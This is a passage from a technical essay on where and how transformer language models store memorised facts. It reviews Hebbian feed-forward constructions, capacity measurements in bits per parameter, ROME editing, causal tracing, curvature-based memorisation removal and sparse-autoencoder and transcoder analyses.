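Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, describe a simpler recipe from the same group. A Hebbian memory is another name for a sum of outer products, after Donald Hebb's idea that connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. The recipe is:

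1. Fill two matrices, A and G, with random numbers.
2. For each key k, compute the activations φ(k) by multiplying Ak and Gk together, neuron by neuron.
3. Set the output matrix to B = Σ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ.

The layer's output for a query q is B φ(q), which is approximately Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · q)². This is the formula from the earlier proof with p = 2. For keys and values that point evenly in all directions, the right answer beats every other by at least

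1 − C · √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. Setting this margin above zero gives the capacity. The number of weights has to grow in proportion to F log F, as in the counting bound. With weights of limited precision, the total number of bits grows by one further logarithmic factor.

Real embeddings don't point evenly in all directions, and in that case the theorem includes penalties for crowded keys, crowded values and unfavourable combinations of the two. Names would probably incur the penalty for crowded keys. If each key is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, all of equal length and at right angles to each other, then the keys for Michael Jordan and Michael Cooper have a similarity of 0.5. Squaring reduces this only to 0.25, and a layer that stores facts about many Michaels would have to overcome the sum of these squared similarities.

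A more efficient variant of the basic recipe chooses its matrices by least squares, using the actual keys and values, and comes within 6 to 10 times the size of trained layers. It still has a formula for every weight, but it is harder to describe in words.

The paper's title refers to a theorem that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for correlations between neurons. Like the key-value form, the equivalence holds for any weights, so it isn't evidence about what training produces.

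### Swapping in other facts

A storage layer is useful only if the rest of the model can read it. To test whether it can, Dugan and colleagues froze a storage layer inside a one-layer transformer and trained the other weights to output the value matching a single key placed among meaningless tokens. They then replaced the storage layer with one holding different facts and measured how often the transformer gave the new answers without further training. They call this fact-adaptive accuracy. A transformer that had memorised the facts in its attention weights would keep giving the old answers.

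Fact-adaptive accuracy was above 99% for both designed layers and separately trained ones. In a similar test with sentences about books and their authors, swapping the layer changed the facts with over 99% accuracy and increased the loss on other words by less than about 3%.

However, the researchers first had to change the architecture. They removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the storage layer, and held some attention matrices fixed so that these couldn't store facts instead, as they explain in their blog post *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. The test shows that a feed-forward layer can serve as a replaceable memory in a transformer, but an ordinary transformer may not separate fact storage from the rest of the network so clearly.

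A transformer can make mistakes even when its feed-forward layer stores every fact, because attention passes the layer a noisy version of the key. Garcia and colleagues found that such a transformer became as accurate as the layer's storage allowed only when the right answers scored above the others by a clear margin. For F facts in d dimensions, Hazy Research gives the tolerable error in the key as about √(d/(F log F)). Ignoring constants, that is about a tenth of the key's length for 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions. Dugan and colleagues also found that adjusting the embeddings to fit more facts into a layer made the layer harder for a transformer to use.

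In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, including its embeddings, on up to 16 facts about each of 4,096 subjects. They then froze the feed-forward layer, invented new facts, and calculated new subject embeddings to match. The frozen layer produced many of the new answers correctly. In this model, the embeddings stored the facts, and the feed-forward layer only selected the one needed to answer the question.

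Pythia's feed-forward layers may still hold facts. Every subject in the experiment had its own row in the embedding table, but a name like "Michael Jordan" spans several tokens, which the model has to combine into one vector. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that middle layers may build such vectors in real models. Selection by later components would then work much as it did in their small transformer.

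### Bits per parameter

Measured capacities of trained models range from about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gave an early estimate by training models on invented biographies with random birth dates, employers and other attributes. Each person's attributes contained about 48 bits of information. Each name added about 12 bits, because the 100,000 names were drawn from 160 million possible ones. The whole set therefore contained about 6 million bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With enough training, models without feed-forward layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

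In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens and measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the data with a model's help. This saving grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds, since training may not find the best weights.

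Liu (2026), in *Memory 2*, tested feed-forward layers on their own by training very small ones to assign random labels to random vectors, and found that they stored 2.4 bits per parameter. A purely linear model stored 1 bit per parameter. Layers with squared ReLU stored more than those with plain ReLU.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report the newest figures in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, repeating each fact up to 40,000 times and carefully tuning the training settings. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the transformer needed a total of 4,617 attention and feed-forward weights.

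This seems to break the counting bound only when the embedding table is left out. Each fact had 16,640 possible answers, or about 14 bits, so the total was about 700,000 bits, which is 152 bits for each of the 4,617 weights. But every subject again had its own row in the embedding table, which held 99% of the parameters. Including those gives about 2.2 bits per parameter, and the six largest datasets all came out between 2.04 and 2.19.

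Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while reducing the number of subjects from 9,216 to 96, which shrank the embedding table. The width needed rose from 6 to 45. The other weights have to store facts that the embeddings can't hold. Language models are closer to this case, because their fixed vocabularies have no entry for most people.

| Study | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
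|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | about 3.6 |
| Liu | Random labels, feed-forward layers only | 2.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, every answer correct | 2.04 to 2.19 |

Some of the differences come from training, since too few repetitions or poor settings make the capacity look smaller. The studies also measured capacity differently. Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial memorisation and used the dataset size that gave the highest total, whereas Basareh and colleagues required every answer to be right. I wouldn't read much into the difference between 2 and 3.6.

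These results also do not explain why Pythia spreads its lookup over several layers. When Basareh and colleagues added layers at a fixed width, capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers, although longer training might have helped the deeper models. Liu speculates that residual connections make layers work roughly in parallel for memorisation, but the layers in Pythia depend on each other.

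### Efficient storage and readable storage

A feed-forward layer would be easiest to interpret if it used separate neurons for separate facts. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a layer, with three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. Each of the three outputs a different item (the subject, the relation or the answer) when the other two items are present in the input. These neurons would be easy to label, but a layer covering 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers would need 3 million of them.

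Even using one neuron per fact wastes capacity. A neuron in Pythia has 5,120 weights. If it stored a single fact with 1,000 possible answers, which takes about 10 bits, it would hold 0.002 bits per weight, a thousandth of the measured capacities. A model that needs most of its capacity for facts therefore can't store many of them this way and has to use superposition.

Real models may not be as full as the measured ones, which were trained on little besides the facts, with many repetitions. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, mixing seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times. A language model could be well below its limit, which would leave room for neurons dedicated to a few famous people, like the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B.

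Dense storage can still be understandable. In the basic Hebbian layer, every neuron takes part in every fact, so looking at one neuron would reveal almost nothing. But each output weight is a sum with one term per fact, so a researcher can delete a fact by subtracting its term from each weight, and can predict likely mistakes from the overlaps between keys. The layer is also a small example of hash and lookup, in which the random input weights scramble the input.

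Hazy Research says that a formula for the weights makes it possible to understand exactly how the facts are stored. This is true of a layer built from a known list of keys and values, but for a trained layer, researchers have neither the list nor the formula. Trained layers also store the same facts in a sixth to a tenth of the parameters, so they probably use some method that the designed layers lack.

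## Is memorised content stored in identifiable places?

A feed-forward layer that stores facts efficiently spreads each one over many weights, so no single weight is dedicated to one fact. A fact could still be stored in an identifiable place on a larger scale, such as a few neurons, one layer, or a set of directions in the weights. Researchers have looked for all of these, usually by changing part of a model and checking whether it still recalls the fact.

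The experiments cover two abilities. Factual recall means answering "basketball" however someone words a question about a player's sport, while recitation means continuing a particular passage word for word. The same damage to a model affects the two quite differently, so a result about recitation needn't hold for facts.

### Knowledge neurons

In an early study, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that each fact depends on a handful of neurons. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They raised each feed-forward neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept only the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which should exclude neurons for grammar or particular words.

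This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact, out of about 37,000. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The researchers also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from these neurons' output weights and adding a multiple of the new one's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of attempts, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

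These effects are real, but they don't show that each fact is stored in a few specific neurons. The number of neurons is small partly because the researchers adjusted their threshold until the average was between two and five. Setting those neurons to zero left about 70% of the right answer's probability, so most of the support for it came from elsewhere. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none, so some of the neurons may respond to "capital of" rather than to Ireland. Dai and colleagues also measured at the gap, where the model produces the answer, and found most of the neurons in the top layers. They would have missed any neurons that retrieve facts at the name.

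### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied the subject's name using causal tracing, the noise-based version of activation patching. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

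They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model supply facts about the subject, and tested this by writing new facts into one of those layers. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the output matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory. Let k be the neurons' activations at the last token of the name, and let v be a layer output that makes the whole model give the new answer. ROME replaces W with

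W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how the activations vary together on ordinary text. For the input k, the new matrix gives exactly v. The factor C⁻¹ limits the effect on other inputs.

After one such edit had changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics, much as it had before the edit. In a test with 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one practically every time, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. Editing knowledge neurons achieved this in only 28.7% of cases, barely more than the 22.2% for the unedited model. ROME also generalised best when applied to roughly the layers that causal tracing had highlighted, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence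 that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it separately at nine different layers, and scored each edit by

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

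where P is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing finds the layer that holds a fact, and editing works by changing what is there, edits should succeed more at layers with a large tracing effect.

The correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

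A ceiling effect may be partly responsible, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, where the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing still added at most about 3 percentage points. Tracing made almost no difference even when the goal was to make the right answer less likely without supplying a new one, although knowing where a fact is stored ought to be especially useful for erasing it.

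Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing. It measures which internal vectors carry information about the answer, while editing success measures where changing the weights can alter the answer, and these can be different places. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit.

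### How an edit can drown out the old fact

Because contributions to an answer's score add up, an edit can change the answer without changing the weights that store the old fact. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the score for "basketball" when the name is Michael Jordan. An edit then makes a sixth layer add 7 to "baseball". The model now answers "baseball", by 7 to 5, although the weights that favoured "basketball" are unchanged. Editing one of the original five layers instead would also remove 1 from "basketball", which would make the answer only slightly easier to change. The edit's success would therefore depend very little on where the old fact was stored.

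ROME's way of choosing v, the edited layer's new output for a name, makes it plausible that an edit overrides the old fact without erasing it. ROME searches for v while the rest of the model runs normally, so v has to outweigh whatever the other layers still contribute to the old answer. The edit replaces one layer's output for that name and leaves the other layers' weights unchanged. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the edited matrix as the original plus a rank-one matrix, so anyone who had the added matrix could subtract it and recover the original exactly.

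Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in roughly this way, but they did not test the idea. They also point out that it would be surprising if new information could enter at almost any layer, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

The edits are narrow, which gives some indirect support. Meng and colleagues note that editing a model to place the Space Needle in another city doesn't change its answer when the prompt starts from Seattle and asks for the city's landmark. Changing that answer takes a second edit. A direct test would measure how much each untouched layer still adds to the old answer after an edit.

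### Locking and isolating layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, June 2026) presents a more detailed method for finding the layers behind a fact. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. All the prompts had one-token answers that the model got right, such as "German" for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

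Their first operation, locking, copies the name's vectors from the output of a chosen layer into all later layers. The model can still use the name when processing the rest of the prompt, but it can't process the name itself any further. The attribute becomes available at the earliest layer where the name can be locked and the model still answers "German". That layer was 4.61 on average in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though it was 15 or even 20 for a few facts. These averages agree well with the early lookup in Pythia.

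Isolating then tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers run a second prompt with a different name of the same type and length, such as Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". They send Merkel's embedding through only a few selected layers, passing the output of each to the next selected layer. The skipped layers in between get the values from the Gates prompt. If the model still outputs "German", the answer didn't depend on having Merkel's information in the skipped layers.

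A search selects layers by jumping as far ahead as possible each time without losing the answer. In the researchers' example, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produces the wrong answer, "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump goes to layer 8. Every layer on the resulting path is needed to produce the answer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the attribute is available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
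| Path length, counting the embedding as a step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Paths almost always contained several layers, so these facts aren't located in a single layer. The evidence for gaps in the paths is weaker in Llama than the title suggests. Two thirds of Llama's paths were unbroken runs of layers, and its average path skipped only 0.7 layers, compared with 2.0 in Qwen.

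The vector at the end of a path was necessary but often not sufficient. When the researchers replaced it and all later vectors at the name with those for Gates, the right answer disappeared more than 99% of the time. But when they supplied only Merkel's final vector to the later layers and used Gates's values everywhere before that, Llama was right in only 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the other cases, information from the name must also have reached the rest of the prompt at an earlier layer. For around 15% of paths, this had to happen as early as layer 0, before the model should have worked out the attribute.

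### Several ways to the same answer

To find the alternative paths in the table, the researchers repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer where the attribute normally becomes available. The new paths were longer and deeper, and had many large gaps. Joining the start of a fact's main path to the end of its alternative worked in at least one combination for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen.

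Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg interpret this as redundancy in how models store and retrieve facts. The redundancy could come from surplus contributions rather than several complete copies of a fact. Suppose five layers add 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 to the right answer, which needs a total of 5 to win. The layers that add 3 and 2 are enough, and so are the three that add 2, 2 and 1. Removing any layer from either set would bring its total below 5, so the search would count both as minimal paths, although the model has only one set of contributions, which adds up to more than it needs. Real layers also depend on each other's outputs, so this can't be the full explanation, but a sum with some surplus would produce many alternative paths, and self-repair could draw on the same surplus.

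The three researchers suggest that their results explain the gap between tracing and editing, because an edit could succeed by changing any necessary step in a path, wherever the knowledge is stored. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-J especially well, because ROME worked at nearly every layer tested, including many that probably come after the attribute is available. The idea that edits override the old fact seems to fit better, although nobody has compared the two explanations in the same model.

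They also looked for a step at which the model identifies the person before retrieving facts about them. They copied the vector at the last token of a name into an unrelated prompt that encourages the model to write out and describe what the vector represents. The full name appeared for at least one layer on only 12.9% of main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, and even less often on alternative paths. This is only weak evidence against a feature such as "is Angela Merkel", because a vector can identify someone without spelling out the name. The method may also miss names that the vector does encode, since Morand and colleagues recovered far more names in other models. The result still suggests that a model can retrieve a fact without first producing an easily readable identity.

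Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg acknowledge that their search can also miss paths because it takes the largest possible jump each time, so the redundancy they report is a lower bound. They also note that it's unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it, or whether they are leftovers from training. The depth of these paths depends partly on which vector the skipped layers receive. When they received Merkel's most recent vector instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93, though their length hardly changed.

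Since each step is a whole layer, the results also can't separate the contribution of the feed-forward layer from that of attention.

### Neurons for relations

Even if individual facts aren't stored in identifiable places, the relations in them might be. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's father, in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured how well each neuron's average activation distinguished prompts with a given relation ("The CEO of NVIDIA is?") from prompts with other relations, then set the 3,000 best neurons to zero. This was about 0.4% of the neurons in the smaller model, though they also counted each number in a feed-forward layer's output as a neuron.

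Zeroing the chosen neurons noticeably reduced accuracy for most relations, even on 50 test facts about subjects that had played no part in choosing them. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. All the prompts for a relation used similar wording, but accuracy usually fell in five other languages too, which suggests that many of the neurons respond to something more general than particular English words.

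Different relations often shared neurons. "Father" and "mother" had 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common in the smaller model, and removing one relation's neurons sometimes made the model better at another. The number of neurons that mattered also varied widely between relations. Zeroing 50 neurons reduced accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, whereas zeroing 50,000 still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%.

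Liu and colleagues also tested whether particular facts depended on particular neurons in these sets. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model got 103 test prompts right with 1,000 neurons set to zero but wrong with 3,000. When the researchers zeroed only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model got 25 of the 103 wrong. Most of the facts were therefore lost because of the combined effect of zeroing all 3,000 neurons, as one would expect if many neurons each add a little to an answer's score.

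These results are compatible with facts being stored in a distributed way. Most of the relation neurons were in the middle layers, while the experiments on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 found the attributes of a name mainly in earlier layers. The early layers may retrieve a person's attributes, and relation neurons may then help to select the right one, much like the relation heads in Pythia. But the results conflict with the idea that everything involved in recall is spread evenly through the model, because damaging a small group of neurons can affect one relation much more than others.

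### Memorised labels

Studies disagree about which layers matter for memorisation. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) surveys earlier work and reports that research on image classifiers mostly pointed to deep layers, while studies of facts in language models variously pointed to lower, middle and final layers. These studies used different models, methods and definitions of memorisation.

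Dankers and Titov studied a task closer to pure memorisation than recalling ordinary facts. They trained four small 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, after giving 15% of the training examples a wrong label at random. To find where the wrong labels were stored in a model, they replaced some of its layers with layers from a model trained on the correct labels. They also reset layers and retrained them on only the correctly labelled examples.

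These methods were first tested on models that could learn the wrong labels in only two known layers. Swapping and retraining nearly always identified those layers, while methods based on gradients or probes were much less reliable.

When the models could use all their layers, changing a single layer usually removed less than 15% as many memorised wrong labels as changing all 12. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, removing the memorised labels completely took 7 to 10 layers. They also found that the layers moved a mislabelled example gradually towards its assigned class, and that deeper layers mattered more in tasks where the model generalised better. The gradual movement resembles how the right sport builds up over Pythia's layers. Wrong labels for film reviews and facts about athletes are different kinds of content, but neither kind seems to be stored in a single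 layer.

### Word-for-word recitation

Models can recite training text in different ways. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied 64-token passages from the training data of Pythia models. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Some of these passages repeat themselves or follow an obvious pattern, so a model can largely guess the continuation without having stored it.

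The researchers trained image-recognition networks to sort passages using only the language model's attention weights. An existing four-category scheme worked poorly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64.7% for its worst category. A scheme with three categories, guessed, recalled and not memorised, scored at least 89% for each. Guessed passages involved strong attention patterns in the lower layers, while recalled passages relied on attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers.

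This may explain why earlier studies placed recitation at opposite ends of the model. However, a repetitive passage produces a distinctive attention pattern because of its content, so accurate sorting doesn't by itself prove that the model uses two different mechanisms. Dentan and colleagues also examined only attention, so their results don't show which feed-forward weights hold a recalled passage. Locating a passage is probably harder than locating a fact, because the model has to produce many tokens in the right order and can use its general knowledge of language for some of them.

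### Why rarely used directions look flat

Memorised content might also share a statistical property instead of a location. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a property at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method depends on how quickly a model's loss increases when someone changes its weights. For a small step of size ε in a direction d, and leaving aside the slope, which is close to zero on average after training, the change is approximately

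change in loss ≈ ½ · ε² · c(d)

where c(d) is the curvature in that direction. A direction here is a pattern of changes to many weights at once, and doesn't have to line up with any neuron.

Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorised example has high curvature, because a slight change to the relevant weights can make the model lose its exact memory of the example. Averaged over a large dataset, however, directions used for memorisation have lower curvature than directions that many examples share. Suppose each of 1,000 passages relies on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for all the others. Each direction's average curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1. A direction that all the passages use for grammar, with a curvature of only 1 for each, has an average of 1, which is ten times as high. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's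 less technical account of the work, therefore describes a flat direction as one where a change affects the loss on very few examples.

Calculating every curvature in a large model is impossible in practice, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For one weight matrix W, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded each input vector a and the gradient g of the loss at the matrix's output. They then formed two averages:

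A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors v of A are the main directions of the inputs, and each eigenvalue μ measures how large the inputs typically are in that direction. The eigenvectors u and eigenvalues λ of G do the same for the gradients. W is exactly the sum of terms Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, each of which takes the input's component along vⱼ and produces an output along uᵢ. The estimated curvature for each term is λᵢμⱼ, which is high when inputs often have a large component along vⱼ and the loss is often sensitive to changes along uᵢ.

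The edit deletes the terms with the lowest curvature. In OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data, the researchers edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25, keeping just enough terms to make up 60% of the total curvature. The calculation needs no examples of memorised text, although they used some to choose which layers to edit.

### What the flat directions support

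Recitation nearly disappeared after the edit, while the model's ability to answer from memory fell much less. The table compares performance before and after.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
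| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Logical expressions with true and false | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The two trivia rows are the most useful to compare. The edited model could still understand and answer trivia questions when given the article, so most of its loss on the closed-book version probably came from worse recall. It also became somewhat worse at predicting text in general, as its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

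The edit damaged arithmetic surprisingly easily. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260. The original model might have memorised sums, or it might calculate them with a precise method that few other texts require. Merullo and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish these possibilities. The same uncertainty applies to facts, because the flatness of a direction shows that few examples depend on it but doesn't establish that it holds a memorised item.

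Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model for company chief executives, but changed by only a few points for more common relations, such as a country's largest city. The researchers ranked the relations by frequency using data from an earlier OLMo model, so the ranking is approximate. Liu and colleagues found a similar tendency when they removed relation neurons. The facts that the 13-billion-parameter model could still recall were generally more frequent in a large collection of web text than those it could not, but the evidence was weaker for the smaller model. A frequent fact may have more weights supporting it, or may depend more on directions that many texts share.

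The Goodfire team also applied this edit to an image classifier they had trained with 10% of its labels randomised. On the images with randomised labels, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label 81.6% of the time before the edit and 3.5% after it, while the rate at which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its training data had not included the true labels for those images. The network could evidently predict many of them using general rules, but the memorised answers had been overriding the result. Hase and colleagues proposed the same kind of relationship between an edited fact and an old one, though this network learned both answers through training.

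Goodfire describes memorised data as occupying a shared region of the curvature spectrum. This locates the data only loosely, since the region contains anything that just a few examples use and doesn't separate facts about which sport different people play. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that some could return after further training.

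The edit may also have acted too late in OLMo to affect how it looks up facts. It changed layers 23 to 25, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, another 32-layer model, usually has the attribute available at the name much earlier. The deleted terms may instead have helped OLMo extract facts or raise the right answer above its competitors. Testing recall after the same edit to the early feed-forward layers would show whether the lookup itself depends on flat directions.

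## Do newer tools make the lookup readable, and does it need to be read?

Experiments that damage or edit weights can roughly locate a memory, but they don't make the weights easier to read. Since 2023, many researchers have instead translated a model's internal vectors into units that a person can label. Google DeepMind's team recommended this approach for studying factual recall after failing to explain Pythia's neurons. The newer tools mostly help researchers work out what the vector at "Jordan" represents, which is much easier than working out how five layers of weights produced it.

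### Dictionaries for vectors and for layers

The labelled units usually come from a sparse autoencoder. For a vector x from the language model, this small network computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec f + c

Training brings x′ as close as possible to x while keeping most of the numbers in f at zero. f has far more numbers than x, and each number in f belongs to a feature with its own direction, a column of W_dec, so x′ is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In 2023, Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

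With made-up numbers, the result for the vector at "Jordan" might be 3 × "basketball" + 2 × "Chicago" + 1 × "surname". A person or another model then labels each feature based on the text that activates it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Adding the feature for unknown entities could make a model refuse to answer questions about familiar ones.

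The autoencoder takes only the finished vector as input, so it would give the same description whether the layers before it used hashing, AND gates or anything else. The description is also incomplete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Rare names are probably among the first things a dictionary of limited size leaves out, because they contribute so little to its average error.

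A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It receives the input to a feed-forward layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b) + c ≈ m(x)

A transcoder can replace a feed-forward layer, and its features give some information about how the layer's inputs lead to its outputs. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

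### Tracing a recalled fact

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers particular prompts. They replaced the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, kept the attention weights from the original run, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". The model evidently computed the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital.

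In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues reproduced this case study in Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. They found that small groups of ordinary neurons represented steps such as getting from a city to its state. More generally, they report that a computation can be described about as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

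In this example, the tracing makes the generalising part readable. Any question about the capital of the state containing a given city requires the state as an intermediate step, and that step appears in the graph. But the model must also recall that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and the graph shows each of these facts only as an arrow from one group of features to another. The researchers can tell that the arrow exists and how strong it is, but not how Haiku's own weights make the association.

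Lindsey's team also asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the same about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Features that favour declining to answer are active by default. For Jordan, features for familiar entities suppressed these default features and the model answered "basketball", while for Batkin the default features stayed active and the model declined. This explains what determines whether the model answers, but not how it recognises Michael Jordan.

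### A table with labelled rows

Suppose a transcoder for one of Pythia's early layers had a feature for every athlete. The feature for Michael Jordan would respond to the two name tokens together and write "basketball", "Chicago" and his other attributes. This would be a lookup table, but more useful than a list of every neuron's activations, because one row would cover everything the layer adds for Jordan. A researcher could look for the feature by name, switch it off, or check whether a misspelling also activates it.

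However, the original layer has about 10,000 neurons and no such rows. The transcoder would not show how those neurons divide the work among athletes, or why changing one of them affects Jordan's sport but not his team. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that transcoders consist of different functions from the network they imitate, so it is hard to relate explanations based on them to the network's parameters. This also makes it hard to predict what editing the parameters will do, or how the network will behave on text unlike the text used to study it.

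A replacement layer could still count as an explanation if it predicted something it was not fitted to, such as the original layer's mistakes. Swapped names like "Michael Duncan" would be a good test, because a table with one row per known athlete should produce almost nothing for a name that belongs to none of them. Pythia's early layers do respond to such names, though with shorter output vectors than for known ones. If a transcoder trained on ordinary text gave the same wrong mixture of attributes as the original layer, it would have captured some of the layer's method as well as its answers.

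Readable features also do not guarantee readable connections between them. If feature A writes the direction d_A and feature B responds to the direction e_B, the strength of the connection through the residual stream is

e_B · d_A

Researchers call this dot product a virtual weight. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so most virtual weights can't be zero. Random directions in Pythia typically overlap by ±0.02, but with a million features, the largest overlap would be about 0.1 by chance.

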